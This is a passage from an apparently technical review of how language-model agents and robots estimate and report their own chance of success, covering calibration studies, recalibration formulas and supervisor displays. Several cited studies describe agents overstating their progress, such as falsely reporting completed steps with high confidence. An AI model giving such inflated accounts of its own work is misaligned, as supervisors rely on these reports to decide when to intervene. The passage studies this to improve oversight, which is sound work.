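| Write a plan first | 0.15 / 0.82 | 0.39 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.67 |
| List several options with probabilities | 0.17 / 0.73 | 0.43 / 0.58 | 0.35 / 0.68 |

Every alternative beat the basic prompt for all three models. There were only 30 tasks, so the small differences between the alternatives mean little. The models are also several generations old now.

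Asking for more self-assessment may also distract the agent from its task. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, average task success fell from 28.6 to 27.0 percent as the prompt asked for more reports of uncertainty. With about 2,500 runs per prompt, a drop this small could be chance. Even the simplest prompt asked for a confidence at each step, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking for confidence at all lowers success.

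When an agent reports its confidence at every step, the engineer has to combine those numbers into a score for the whole run. Multiplying them is unreliable because errors at different steps are rarely independent. The product also shrinks as a run gets longer. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text, the product of a GPT-5.1 agent's step confidences separated successes from failures with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96. Random numbers in place of the confidences did about as well, at 0.92 to 0.94, because failed runs tended to be longer. The paper reporting these results prints a formula with a root that would cancel most of this effect, so the results probably come from the plain product. An engineer should compare any combined score with a simple count of steps.

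### Repeating the attempt

An engineer who can check the results can have the agent do the same task ten times and count the successes. This resembles the truck's simulations, except that the agent actually does the task each time, so each run takes as much time and computation as the job itself. Seven successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate from about 35 to 93 percent. The engineer also needs a test copy of the office's booking system, because otherwise the agent may make ten real reservations.

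When nobody can check the results in advance, the engineer can measure agreement instead:

1. At each step, ask the model for several alternative actions.
2. Group the actions that would have the same effect.
3. Use the share in the largest group as the confidence for that step.

With ten samples at each of 30 steps, the model has to write 300 replies instead of 30. Grouping equivalent replies is also difficult. Software can recognise that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences for the task.

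Models can also agree because they share a mistake. For 100 programming tasks, Kaddour and colleagues asked each of three models to predict, before any work began, whether an agent built on that model would complete the task. All three made the same prediction on 87 percent of the tasks, and only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right.

Yu and colleagues found some benefit from sampling alternative actions before asking for confidence. The calibration error fell from 0.18 to 0.14 over 15 rounds, with most of the gain in the first ten. The exact gain is uncertain because they report different starting errors for their three sampling techniques, which should all have the same error before the first round.

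### Fitting a formula to past runs

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, estimate confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words:

1. Run the agent on tasks with known answers, and save the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes.
2. Convert each run into 48 numbers, such as how these probabilities change between steps, how much they vary within a step, and how many steps the run took.
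3. Fit a logistic regression, a formula that weights these numbers to predict success.
4. Apply the formula to each new run.

The calculation is quick, and a few hundred labelled runs are enough to fit it. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the method reduced the calibration error from 0.454 for stated confidence to 0.102 and raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.71. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, the calibration error fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. Much of the fall in calibration error on the exam may come from learning that the agent usually fails. The method's Brier score there was 0.090, the same as an agent would get by always reporting 10 percent if one answer in ten were right.

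The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal, and its main version scores a run only after it ends, which is too late to stop a bad one. The labels for which answers were correct also came from another language model, and they matched human experts' judgments 90 to 95 percent of the time.

### Training the agent to predict its own result

An engineer who can retrain the model can reward it for accurate confidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B:

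1. The agent attempts a task six times and states, with each action, the probability that the whole attempt will succeed.
2. The result of the attempt, Y, becomes the label for every step in it, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Each stated confidence, c, earns a reward of 1 − (c − Y)². A report of 0.8 earns 0.96 if the attempt succeeds and 0.36 if it fails.
4. Training makes the model more likely to repeat replies that did better than the average for that task.

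This reward is the Brier score reversed so that higher is better, and the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. Hathidara also added smaller rewards for using the right format and for giving varied or less extreme numbers. Training took 120 rounds of four tasks each, with 2,880 attempts in total.

On ALFWorld, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, while task success stayed at about 20 percent. Part of that gain came from learning to report low numbers, as Hathidara acknowledges. Only 5.7 percent of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failures ran longer. For example, a 20 percent success rate would give this figure if successes took 12 steps and failures took 50. An agent that always reported 0.057 would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

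The first three steps are a better test because agents can't yet use the length of the run to predict whether it will succeed. Reporting the same confidence every time would score about 0.16 on these steps, and the trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157. In the tenth of these steps with the highest reported confidence, the success rate rose from 49 percent before training to between 56 and 66 percent after.

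Hathidara then compared attempts at the same task. On ALFWorld, training had made the agent better at identifying hard tasks from the first step, but had not clearly improved its ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Its report would therefore help a manager decide whether to delegate a job, but wouldn't help much in deciding whether to stop the agent halfway. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training did help the agent tell good attempts from bad ones, though only in the early steps.

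In a version of the method that needs less computation, the model learned from recorded runs instead of making new attempts. The AUROC of its stated confidence over all steps rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the reply scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 respectively, so stated confidence did better only on WebShop.

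### Eight models on household tasks

*EmbodiedMonitor*, published in November 2026, tests confidence before, during and after a task. It ran eight models in a simulated home: three from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one each from Google, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks, which ranged from waving a hand to multi-stage jobs such as cleaning a stain with a mop and then sitting down. At each turn, the agent received an image from its own viewpoint, a text list of visible objects and a history of its actions. In about half of the 800 runs, the simulator interfered without warning, for example by making the agent drop an object.

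Before starting, the agent forecast which of the task's requirements it would satisfy. During the task, it reported which requirements were already satisfied, whether its last action had led to progress, a setback or no change, and what it now expected to achieve by the end. Afterwards, it judged what it had achieved. With every report, it gave its confidence, q, that the report was correct, and the researchers checked each report against the simulator's records.

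This q is closer to certainty than to self-confidence, so a builder needs both q and the forecast to work out the probability of success. When the agent forecasts full completion, q is its stated probability of success. For any lesser forecast, the agent's probability of success is at most 1 − q.

As the tasks went on, the agents forecast the final result more accurately but reported their current progress less accurately. In the late stage, all eight models overestimated how much they had completed, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. The researchers suggest that progress is easy to judge early on, when almost nothing is done, and harder later, when the agent has to check whether each new action worked and whether earlier achievements still hold.

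In these late progress reports, seven of the eight models reported lower confidence, but their confidence fell less than their accuracy did. The confidence of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 96.2 and 96.9 percent throughout. The table shows the range across the eight models for each kind of report.

| Report | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the task | 14.4–55.2% | 0.72–0.87 |
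| Current progress | 4.6–22.8% | 0.63–0.93 |
| Effect of the last action | 5.6–30.3% | 0.53–0.83 |
| Forecast during the task | 9.2–44.5% | 0.72–0.81 |
| Judgement after the task | 9.2–35.4% | 0.69–0.86 |

The judgement after the task should be the easiest, since nothing remains to predict. It was more accurate than the first forecast for every model, but the agents still reported completing more than they had.

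### How false progress spreads to the forecast

The agents recognised real progress fairly well. In most of their errors about the last action, they either reported progress when nothing had changed or missed a setback.

In one run, an agent told to eat bread ate an aubergine and reported with 96 percent confidence that it had made progress. Acting on the wrong object accounted for about 71 percent of false progress reports from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 67 percent from the DeepSeek model. GPT-6.1 Terra, also from OpenAI, more often acted on the right object without meeting the task's conditions. Other agents counted preparation as progress, such as opening a cupboard to look for bread, or counted the same achievement twice. These shares are approximate because GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the eight models tested, categorized the errors.

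Agents easily missed setbacks when they relied on what they had meant to do. After the simulator made one agent drop its bread, the agent inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was still visible on the floor. Another agent dropped its mop and reported, with 99 percent confidence, that nothing had changed. It had noticed that the mopping failed but not that it no longer held the mop.

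These mistakes affected the forecasts. In 87.5 percent of consecutive report pairs, the agent kept the same forecast, usually that it would complete everything. When it kept a forecast after reporting progress, its confidence in the forecast tended to rise, even if the reported progress was false. When it changed its forecast while reporting false progress, the predicted completion rose by an average of 30.6 percentage points and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

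A builder can interrupt this process by checking each claimed achievement against the latest observation before the agent updates its forecast. The check should include earlier achievements, since an agent that has recorded "holding the mop" may never check whether it still is.

### Overconfident scores that still rank well

Suppose an office agent handles 100 requests. It reports a confidence of 0.97 on 50 of them and completes 40, and it reports 0.90 on the other 50 and completes 20. Both numbers are far too high. But a manager who can check only 50 results would find 30 of the 40 failures by checking those with the lower score, compared with about 20 if she chose at random. The AUROC is 0.71, near the bottom of the range for household forecasts made before the task.

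Most of the models in *EmbodiedMonitor* had this kind of useful but inflated confidence. Combining reports from all the tasks could make the ranking look better than it is within any one task, so *EmbodiedMonitor* also calculated the AUROC separately for each run. On current progress, seven of the eight models then scored between 0.70 and 0.95, and Gemini scored 0.56.

An agent that ranks tasks well by its chance of success still needs a sensible cut-off for deciding which ones to accept. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts that each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half. If a model predicts an 80 percent chance of success on every contract, its predicted profit is 60 cents per contract, but accepting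 them all would earn nothing on average.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the inflated estimates led them to accept too many contracts. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to accept only about half, and its profits rose, although its estimates were still too high and its ability to rank the contracts had hardly changed. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even.

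### Recalibrating stated confidence

The *EmbodiedMonitor* researchers corrected the numbers with a version of Platt calibration:

q′ = σ(a × logit(q) + b)

Here logit(q) is ln(q / (1 − q)), the logarithm of the odds, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts the result back to a probability. An engineer chooses a and b to fit past reports and their outcomes. A negative b lowers every probability. Values of a below 1 bring the log-odds closer together, and values above 1 spread them out.

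Suppose an agent reports q = 0.95, and past runs give a = 0.5 and b = −0.8:

- logit(0.95) = ln(19) = 2.94
- 0.5 × 2.94 − 0.8 = 0.67
- σ(0.67) = 0.66

The manager should therefore read "95 percent" as about 66 percent. With the same values, a report of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and a report of 0.5 becomes 0.31. For the agent with 100 requests, a = 1.40 and b = −3.48 would correct 0.97 to 0.80 and 0.90 to 0.40. A stated confidence of exactly 1 has an infinite logit, so the engineer has to cap the reports before correcting them, perhaps at 0.99.

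The researchers fitted the formula separately for each model and kind of report, then tested it on tasks they had not used for fitting. Calibration error fell in every case. For forecasts made before the task, it fell from 14.4–55.2 percent to 7.3–13.4 percent. Some of the remaining error may be noise, because each model made only 100 of these forecasts.

As with the robot arm that arranged blocks, recalibration can't improve a poor ranking. Gemini's reports on its last action had an AUROC of only 0.53. After recalibration, their calibration error was just 0.03 percent, because the corrected confidences were so similar that they all fell in one bin, and their average matched the model's accuracy.

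One curve for a whole run can also hide errors that change from step to step. Lin and colleagues had an agent answer 300 questions by searching for information, with a limit of six steps per question. Its stated chance of success was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Most runs finished in three steps, and 77 percent of those succeeded, compared with 13 percent of the runs that reached the limit.

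Fitting a single curve to all the reports reduced the calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028, but the late reports remained almost as overconfident as before. The early reports were underconfident, and there were many more of them. A formula that used only the step number had a better Brier score than the agent's stated confidence (0.228 versus 0.251). An engineer could therefore add the step number to the recalibration formula if the records include enough long runs.

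### Forecasts on software tasks

Programming is a convenient way to study self-assessment because hidden tests can show whether the code works. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require an agent to edit several files. They asked for confidence estimates before, during and after the work.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters through | Estimate after finishing |
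|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell during the work and rose again once there was finished code to review. The fall was about as large on successful runs as on failures, so it was little use as a warning. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the reviewer gives higher estimates because the finished code looks plausible. For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than standard reviews afterwards, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

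Telling the reviewer to find bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount on good and bad code, which a recalibration curve could have achieved without a search for bugs. Kaddour and colleagues report that such a curve reduced GPT's error to 0.01. They probably fitted and tested it on the same 100 tasks, since even a constant estimate equal to the true success rate would usually differ from the observed rate on 100 new tasks by about 0.04. For Gemini and Claude, the search for bugs lowered the estimates more on bad code than on good code, which suggests that it found some real faults, though again the evidence is weak.

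Barkan and colleagues saw a different pattern on SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of programming tasks. They asked the working agent itself for an estimate after every action, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The two studies used different models and tasks, and a separate reviewer may also be less affected by the agent's own account of its progress. A builder can't assume which way confidence will drift in a new system.

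Newer models are still overconfident. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own run and forecast its score on hidden test cases. Every model's average forecast was too high, by amounts ranging from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Gemini 4 Argon, even though the models had been told that the hidden cases could differ from the practice ones and had been asked to name the main risk. On tasks where the hidden cases differed by design, the agents predicted only 27 percent of the actual drop in score.

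Agents can be pessimistic about other things, such as how long they will take. *AgentTime* (2026) compares agents' forecast and actual running times on 222 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated on 83 percent of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 66 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 on 63 percent. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, while the median running times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes respectively. A correction that lowers an agent's stated chance of success therefore shouldn't be applied to its stated chance of meeting a deadline, which needs separate records to correct.

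### Separating the sources of doubt

A single stated probability doesn't show why an agent is uncertain, and neither does a total FaMSeC score. Lin and colleagues recommend a different response to each cause. If a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask about it. If the agent lacks a fact, it should look it up or pass the task on, and if a tool is unreliable, it should check the result another way. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) similarly separates ambiguous input and gaps in knowledge from the randomness in a model's word selection.

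*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* makes the most direct attempt to measure doubt about the instruction. Before each action, the model rates the request from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing), and it asks the user for clarification if the rating is at least 0.5. It states its confidence in the action separately. To test this, the researcher removed details from half the tasks, so that "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere".

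Averaged over five models, the separate rating was much better at prompting useful questions than a single confidence score, as measured by F1. F1 combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of unclear tasks that prompted a question. The separate rating's average F1 was 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks, but an agent that asked about every task would have scored 0.67, because half the tasks were unclear. The share of correct decisions is more informative. It averaged about 68 percent on the household tasks, somewhat better than the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin, but about 49 percent on the shopping tasks, which is no better than chance.

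*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) measures doubt about the environment by using a separate prompt to get an estimated probability that a task is feasible. It scores these estimates on 32 blocked retail tasks and 32 feasible versions of the same tasks. The estimates don't affect what the working agent does, so the test measures only the reported probabilities.

Yu and colleagues separated their Minecraft agents' confidence in what they saw from their confidence in their reasoning. Perception confidence had an AUROC of 0.79 when checked against the game's record of the scene, and reasoning confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 when checked against task success. Because the two checks were different, the higher figure doesn't mean that perception confidence better predicts task success.

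These measures resemble some of FaMSeC's factors. The matching in the next table is an inference, and none of these studies tested it.

| Source of doubt | Possible measure | Closest factor |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Stated rating of how complete the request is | Intent alignment |
| The environment | Stated feasibility, or checks of claims against observations | Model validity |
| The agent's ability | Comparison with a stronger model on the same tasks | Solver quality |
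| The likely result | Recalibrated probability of success | Outcome assessment |
| The record | Success rate on similar past tasks | Past experience |

The third row would use a trusted solver, as FaMSeC does. An engineer could run a stronger, more expensive model than the agent's on a sample of tasks and record how much more often it succeeds. If both models fail on a task, the cause may be the request or the environment rather than the agent's ability.

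Asking one model for all five scores would take less compute, but the scores might not be separate measurements. A model that gives the instruction a low score may then give low scores to everything else in the same reply. An engineer can test for this by changing one thing at a time. Removing the date from a room booking should mainly lower the score for the instruction, disconnecting the calendar should lower the score for the environment, and switching to a weaker model should lower the score for ability. If all the scores fall together each time, the agent is reporting the same general doubt in every score.

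## Reporting self-confidence to the person in charge

A supervisor reads a confidence report in order to make a decision, so a builder should work out how that decision depends on the probability of success before designing a display. Suppose a completed delivery is worth 1 point to the dispatcher, a failed one costs her 3, and cancelling costs 0.25 because the customer has to wait until tomorrow. (These payoffs are only illustrative.) If the probability of success is p, approving the run earns p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, on average. She should approve when that is better than losing 0.25:

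4p − 3 > −0.25, so p > 0.6875

If success gains G points, failure loses L and cancelling loses C, the threshold is (L − C)/(G + L). If a failure cost 10 points instead of 3, she would need a probability of success above 0.89. Someone who delegates office work to a language-model agent can use the same rule. In the earlier recalibration example, a stated confidence of 95 percent became 66 percent, which with these payoffs would change the decision from approve to cancel.

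The dispatcher can't compare this threshold with an outcome score that runs from −1 to +1. The table shows what happens if she does.

| Delivery | Outcome score | Chance of success | Better decision | Decision if she reads the score as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored only as success or failure | 0.5 | 75% | Approve | Cancel |
| Margin of −5 or +45 points, equally likely | 0.8 | 50% | Cancel | Approve |
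| Arrives exactly on the deadline, with a standard of zero points | −1 | 95% | Approve | Cancel |

Rescaling the score to run from 0 to 1 would fix only the first row. For the other two rows, she needs the share of simulated runs that met the standard, corrected against real results where the company has them. The display can still show the outcome score as a measure of margin, as long as it has no percent sign.

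### A delivery game with 255 supervisors

Israelsen and colleagues describe the largest of the FaMSeC experiments, in which 255 people acted as dispatchers for a simulated doughnut truck that planned with a tree search. The participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person saw randomly generated maps with different starting points and destinations, and approved or cancelled each delivery. Some saw the outcome score, some the solver score, some both and some neither, with the scores translated into words. The researchers paid participants for approved deliveries that succeeded, and penalised them heavily for approving a run that ended in capture and lightly for cancelling.

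People who saw both scores did significantly better than the other groups, completing more deliveries on average. They also reported slightly more trust in the truck. Their advantage over the groups that saw only one score is some evidence for showing both, perhaps because a supervisor can tell from a poor solver score that the outcome score may not reflect the difficulty of the map.

However, the number of completed deliveries doesn't fully measure good supervision. Suppose half the maps are easy, with a 0.9 chance of success, and half are hard, with a 0.3 chance. Under the payoffs above, a dispatcher who approves all 100 runs completes about 60 and loses 60 points. One who approves only the easy runs completes about 45 and gains 17.5 points. Counting completions would favour the first dispatcher. Israelsen and colleagues' summary doesn't give the number of captures, the exact payments or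 the size of the effects, so a builder can't use it to work out how much the reports were worth.

### Informed, random and missing reports

A display might also help just by making people pay attention. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed tried to separate this effect from the value of the information by including robots that reported nonsense. They recruited 155 people on Mechanical Turk to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. Hitting a crater ended the task at once, and patches of debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself. The map showed only the robot's surroundings and the places it had already explored.

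Participants could switch between driving the robot and letting it drive itself, or abort the task. They began each task with 5 points and lost 5 for failing, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each manual move. A safe manual drive of 30 moves therefore left 2 points, the same as aborting. Letting the robot drive itself gave a higher expected score than either if its chance of success was above 40 percent.

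Every participant did some tasks without reports. For the other tasks, a sentence above the map gave the robot's confidence, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". Some participants received informed reports, which the software calculated from 100 simulated runs, and others received one of the five labels at random. The researchers also had some robots always follow their computed policy and others follow it only half the time and otherwise move at random.

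Failures were significantly less common with informed reports than with none, with an effect size of 0.22 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Good driving had a larger effect, at 0.35. People also aborted more tasks when they had a report, including some that would otherwise have failed. Aborting was worthwhile only when the chance of success was really poor.

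Three features of the analysis limit what a builder can conclude:

- The test compared informed reports with no reports. The researchers plotted the results for random reports but left them out of the test, so it doesn't establish that informed reports led to fewer failures than random ones.
- The test treated 904 tasks as independent, although each participant did about eight tasks in all. Careful people tend to be careful on every task, which makes the evidence weaker than the published p-value suggests.
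- The software apparently simulated the robot's intended policy even for robots that followed it only half the time. Their "informed" reports would then have been too optimistic.

The clearest result was that people did much more of the driving themselves after a report of "bad" or "very bad" confidence than after "good" or "very good". The researchers measured this by subtracting the participant's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total, so a robot that made 20 of 30 moves scored (20 − 10)/30, or 0.33. People tended to respond this way whether or not the report was accurate. For a builder, this means an inaccurate report can do as much harm as an accurate one does good.

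Some participants kept using the automatic mode after a poor report, and the researchers suggest looking for a bias towards automation. Doing so may also have been sensible, because participants could see nearby craters and could save points by letting the robot drive over clear ground and taking over near danger.

*I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022), also by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, reports better performance, better-informed choices of when to let the robot drive, and increased trust. It should not count as independent confirmation, because the two papers probably report the same experiment. The project page *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making* describes a study of 155 people in a grid-world game and summarises the findings in almost the same words.

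The papers differ on trust. In the first paper, informed reports raised trust in the robot's capability and reliability, but neither increase was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25). The increases were roughly 0.1 and 0.05 standard deviations, calculated from the published statistics, while good driving raised the same ratings by 1.13 and 1.0. Even this weak evidence for reports may be overstated, because the 155 participants filled in about two questionnaires each and the test seems to have counted every questionnaire four times, once for each task it covered.

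### More trust and better-placed trust

A good report should sometimes lower trust, so a small rise in trust is not a disappointing result. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Designing autonomous robots for use on Mars and closer to home* (2024), Nick Conlon says his group doesn't want people to trust a robot so much that they drive it off a cliff, or so little that they leave it unused.

Suppose dispatchers approve 60 percent of runs when they have no report, and a company tests two displays on the same mix of easy and hard maps.

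| | Easy runs approved | Hard runs approved | All runs approved | Average points per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 60% | 60% | 60% | −0.46 |
| Reassuring display | 90% | 90% | 90% | −0.57 |
| Informative display | 90% | 20% | 55% | −0.02 |

The reassuring display produces the most trust but the worst results. With the informative display, dispatchers approve fewer runs than with no report, but they lose far less. An evaluator should therefore record approvals separately for tasks that were worth attempting and tasks that were not. A simulator makes this practical because the evaluator can run each cancelled delivery afterwards to see what would have happened.

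Israelsen and colleagues think trust rose only slightly in the delivery game because supervisors' expectations matched the truck's real abilities on a difficult task. That is plausible, since the same people also performed better. But a small average change could equally come from a questionnaire that doesn't measure the right thing. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed suspect their own questionnaire has this problem, because it covers a robot's performance. A participant may rate the driving and ignore the quality of the reports. Someone paired with a robot that drives badly but always reports its weaknesses might reasonably distrust the driving and trust the reports, and a single rating can't record both.

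### How people read a success rate

Outside FaMSeC, *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how people without robotics training use a plain percentage, the share of a robot's attempts that succeeded. Developers usually report the performance of robot foundation models, which are general-purpose models that control robots on a wide range of tasks, in this way. The researchers recruited 112 people online, excluded 11, and showed the rest 16 household tasks from published evaluations, such as moving a carrot from a sink to a plate.

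Before each task, participants saw some combination of four kinds of information:

- the robot's estimated chance of success
- its estimate of how it was most likely to fail
- its real success rate on a similar task
- a real failure on a similar task

After rating their confidence, participants watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the video at random, with the odds of showing a success matching the robot's real success rate.

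People were more comfortable letting the robot do the task in their home when its success rate was higher. The success rate accounted for about 26 percent of the variation in their answers, compared with only about 1 percent for the number of kinds of information they received. Descriptions of failures made people feel better informed but not more comfortable.

Only the robot's estimated chance of success significantly improved people's predictions of the result, and with it they were right 61.9 percent of the time. The average success rate was about 66 percent, so someone who predicted success every time would have done slightly better. However, the predictions were inferred from a five-point scale, with "neutral" answers counted as predictions of failure, so the figure may underestimate what people understood.

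Participants may also have been overconfident. When they expressed the highest confidence that a robot would succeed, the average estimate on their screen was only about 76 percent, which means about one attempt in four would fail. Approval would still be worthwhile with the payoffs at the start of this section, but not if a failure lost 10 points. One participant said that an estimate below 70 percent "felt iffy", a cut-off close to the dispatcher's threshold. A fixed personal cut-off like this is risky because the right cut-off is much lower for closing an oven door than for carrying an heirloom vase.

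All the percentages in this study were real success rates, though the researchers presented some of them as the robot's own estimates. The results therefore show how people use accurate estimates, but not whether they would notice inaccurate ones.

### Words or numbers

The FaMSeC experiments with participants reported scores in words, and none compared words with numbers. Words are quick to read and don't suggest more precision than the simulation can support, but their meaning depends on boundaries that the reader never sees. In the grid-world study, "good" covered scores from 0.25 to 0.75 on a scale from −1 to +1, which is 0.625 to 0.875 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a later experiment with a physical robot, Conlon and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1 and called scores from 0.6 to 0.75 "good". A score of 0.8 on that scale is therefore "good" in the first study and "very good" in the second.

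Even if these scores were probabilities, both ranges for "good" would include the dispatcher's threshold of 0.69. She would need to approve some "good" runs and cancel others, but couldn't tell which from the label. A builder who prefers words to numbers should put a boundary at the threshold and move it when the payoffs change.

A number lets the supervisor apply her own threshold. Sheidlower and colleagues gave each rate in two forms, as in "1/5 times, or 20% of the time". A count such as "5 of 6 real deliveries" also shows how much evidence there is and that the figure comes from real data rather than an estimate. In the online study, 31 participants said they preferred real data and 30 preferred estimates, so a display that gives only one will leave many people without the figure they prefer.

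### One score or several

The delivery game results support showing at least two scores, but the game tested only the outcome and solver scores, and adding more may not help further. In Sheidlower and colleagues' study, each extra kind of information made people feel better informed, but only one of the four improved their predictions. Users who are asked what they want will usually ask for more. The most common request, from 38 participants, was for more of the same kinds of information.

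A self-confidence figure is worth reporting if it could change what the supervisor does. In *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (Frasca and Scheutz, 2022), a robot simulates a task and estimates its chance of success, the point at which it is most likely to fail, and how long the task will take. A dispatcher, for example, could use the chance of success to decide whether to approve the run, the likely failure point to decide when to watch, and the expected time to decide what to promise the customer.

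The most likely failure isn't always the one that matters most, so Sheidlower and colleagues recommend describing both the common failures and the worst one. They repeated part of their study in a university lobby, where 14 people watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf. One participant worried about a can falling on their ceramic floor tiles. The arm might hover over a can without picking it up far more often than it drops one, but dropping a can is the failure that could break a tile.

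For a supervisor who can only approve or cancel, the main display could show the probability of success, the worst plausible failure and any factor that has fallen below its own standard. The remaining scores can go on a second screen for the engineer, who also needs to know which rule the software uses to combine them.

### Stating the standard and letting the user change it

In the grid-world study, the software counted a run as acceptable if its total reward was at least zero, which meant reaching the goal within 100 moves without falling into a crater. The report mentioned only "navigating to the goal". Leaving out the move limit and the craters did little harm in a game with one obvious aim, but a dispatcher with several customers needs to know which deadline the score refers to. A complete report might read "Arrive within ten steps without capture: 70 of 100 simulated runs."

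Conlon and colleagues gave the supervisor of their physical robot a control for setting the standard and a button for requesting a new report, which is useful when requirements change during the day. In the opening example, the truck arrived safely within six steps in 40 percent of simulated runs and within ten steps in 70 percent. If the customer agrees to wait, the probability rises from well below the approval threshold to just above it.

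A dispatcher might relax the deadline just to get a better number. To discourage this, the display should show the original deadline beside the new one, and the software should log who changed it. The payoffs may also need to change. If a ten-step delivery is worth only half a point because the doughnuts are cold, the threshold rises to 2.75/3.5, or about 0.79, and she should still cancel.

### Before the task or throughout it

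Both large FaMSeC experiments tested only reports made before the task, and these can go out of date during a longer task. Updating the report along the way avoids this problem but requires a new threshold, because cancelling halfway has different consequences from cancelling at the start. Suppose a cancelled truck has to be towed home, which loses 1 point. Continuing is then better whenever p is above 0.5. If p is 0.6, it is therefore better to cancel while the truck is at the depot, but to continue once it is under way.

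Conlon demonstrated event-triggered reports with a physical robot that had to cross a laboratory within 100 seconds. The robot's software recalculated its confidence when observations became surprising. In each of ten runs, a cardboard box appeared in the robot's path. The robot stopped and reported "very bad" confidence, and the supervisor took over with a games controller and steered it round the box. He then handed back control, and the robot reported "very good" confidence and finished the route by itself.

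The supervisor was Conlon, who knew about the box and had designed the reports, so the trial shows that the parts work together but gives no evidence about other people's decisions. The recalculations may also be too slow. If each of the two had taken 46 seconds, as in the simulation tests, they would have used 92 of the 100 seconds. A supervisor who can see a box on the camera will probably not wait 46 seconds for a report that the robot is stuck.

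Frequent updates can also distract. As calculated earlier, checking a perfect model once a second would produce eight or nine false alarms a minute. If the dispatcher needed ten seconds to deal with each, a minute of driving would take about 85 seconds of her attention. The software can recalculate at any frequency, provided that it alerts her only when the result might change her decision. For example, it should alert her to a fall from 0.72 to 0.62 before departure, but not to a fall from 0.95 to 0.85.

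Random variation can make the display give wrong advice when each estimate comes from a small simulation. If a truck's real chance of success stays at 0.75, ten runs will produce six or fewer successes 22 percent of the time, and the display will wrongly advise the dispatcher to cancel. More runs reduce the problem. Using two separate thresholds also helps. For example, the display could raise an alert when the estimate falls below 0.65 and clear it only when the estimate rises above 0.75.

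*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) studies when a robot should alert its supervisor, using human participants and a physical exploration robot. Each participant supervises the robot for three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts triggered by a fixed threshold, and one in which a learned policy decides when to alert. Participants decide for themselves whether the robot needs help, even after an alert. The session without alerts is an important comparison because an attentive supervisor may notice a stuck robot on the map anyway.

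Another way to avoid unwanted interruptions is to report confidence only when the supervisor asks. In *Can you do this?* (2020), a small humanoid robot answers spoken questions about its chances of success before, during and after a task. But a supervisor who has no reason to worry won't ask, and a robot that has just met an unexpected obstacle may need help before she asks. A builder could combine answers on demand with alerts for changes that cross the threshold.

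### How bad reports affect decisions

Suppose a dispatcher believes every number she sees and follows the approval rule exactly. On the same equal mix of easy and hard maps, different reports would lead to these results:

| Report on easy maps | Report on hard maps | Her decision | Average points per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Cancels everything | −0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | Approves easy runs only | 0.175 |
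| 0.95 | 0.75 | Approves everything | −0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | Cancels everything | −0.25 |

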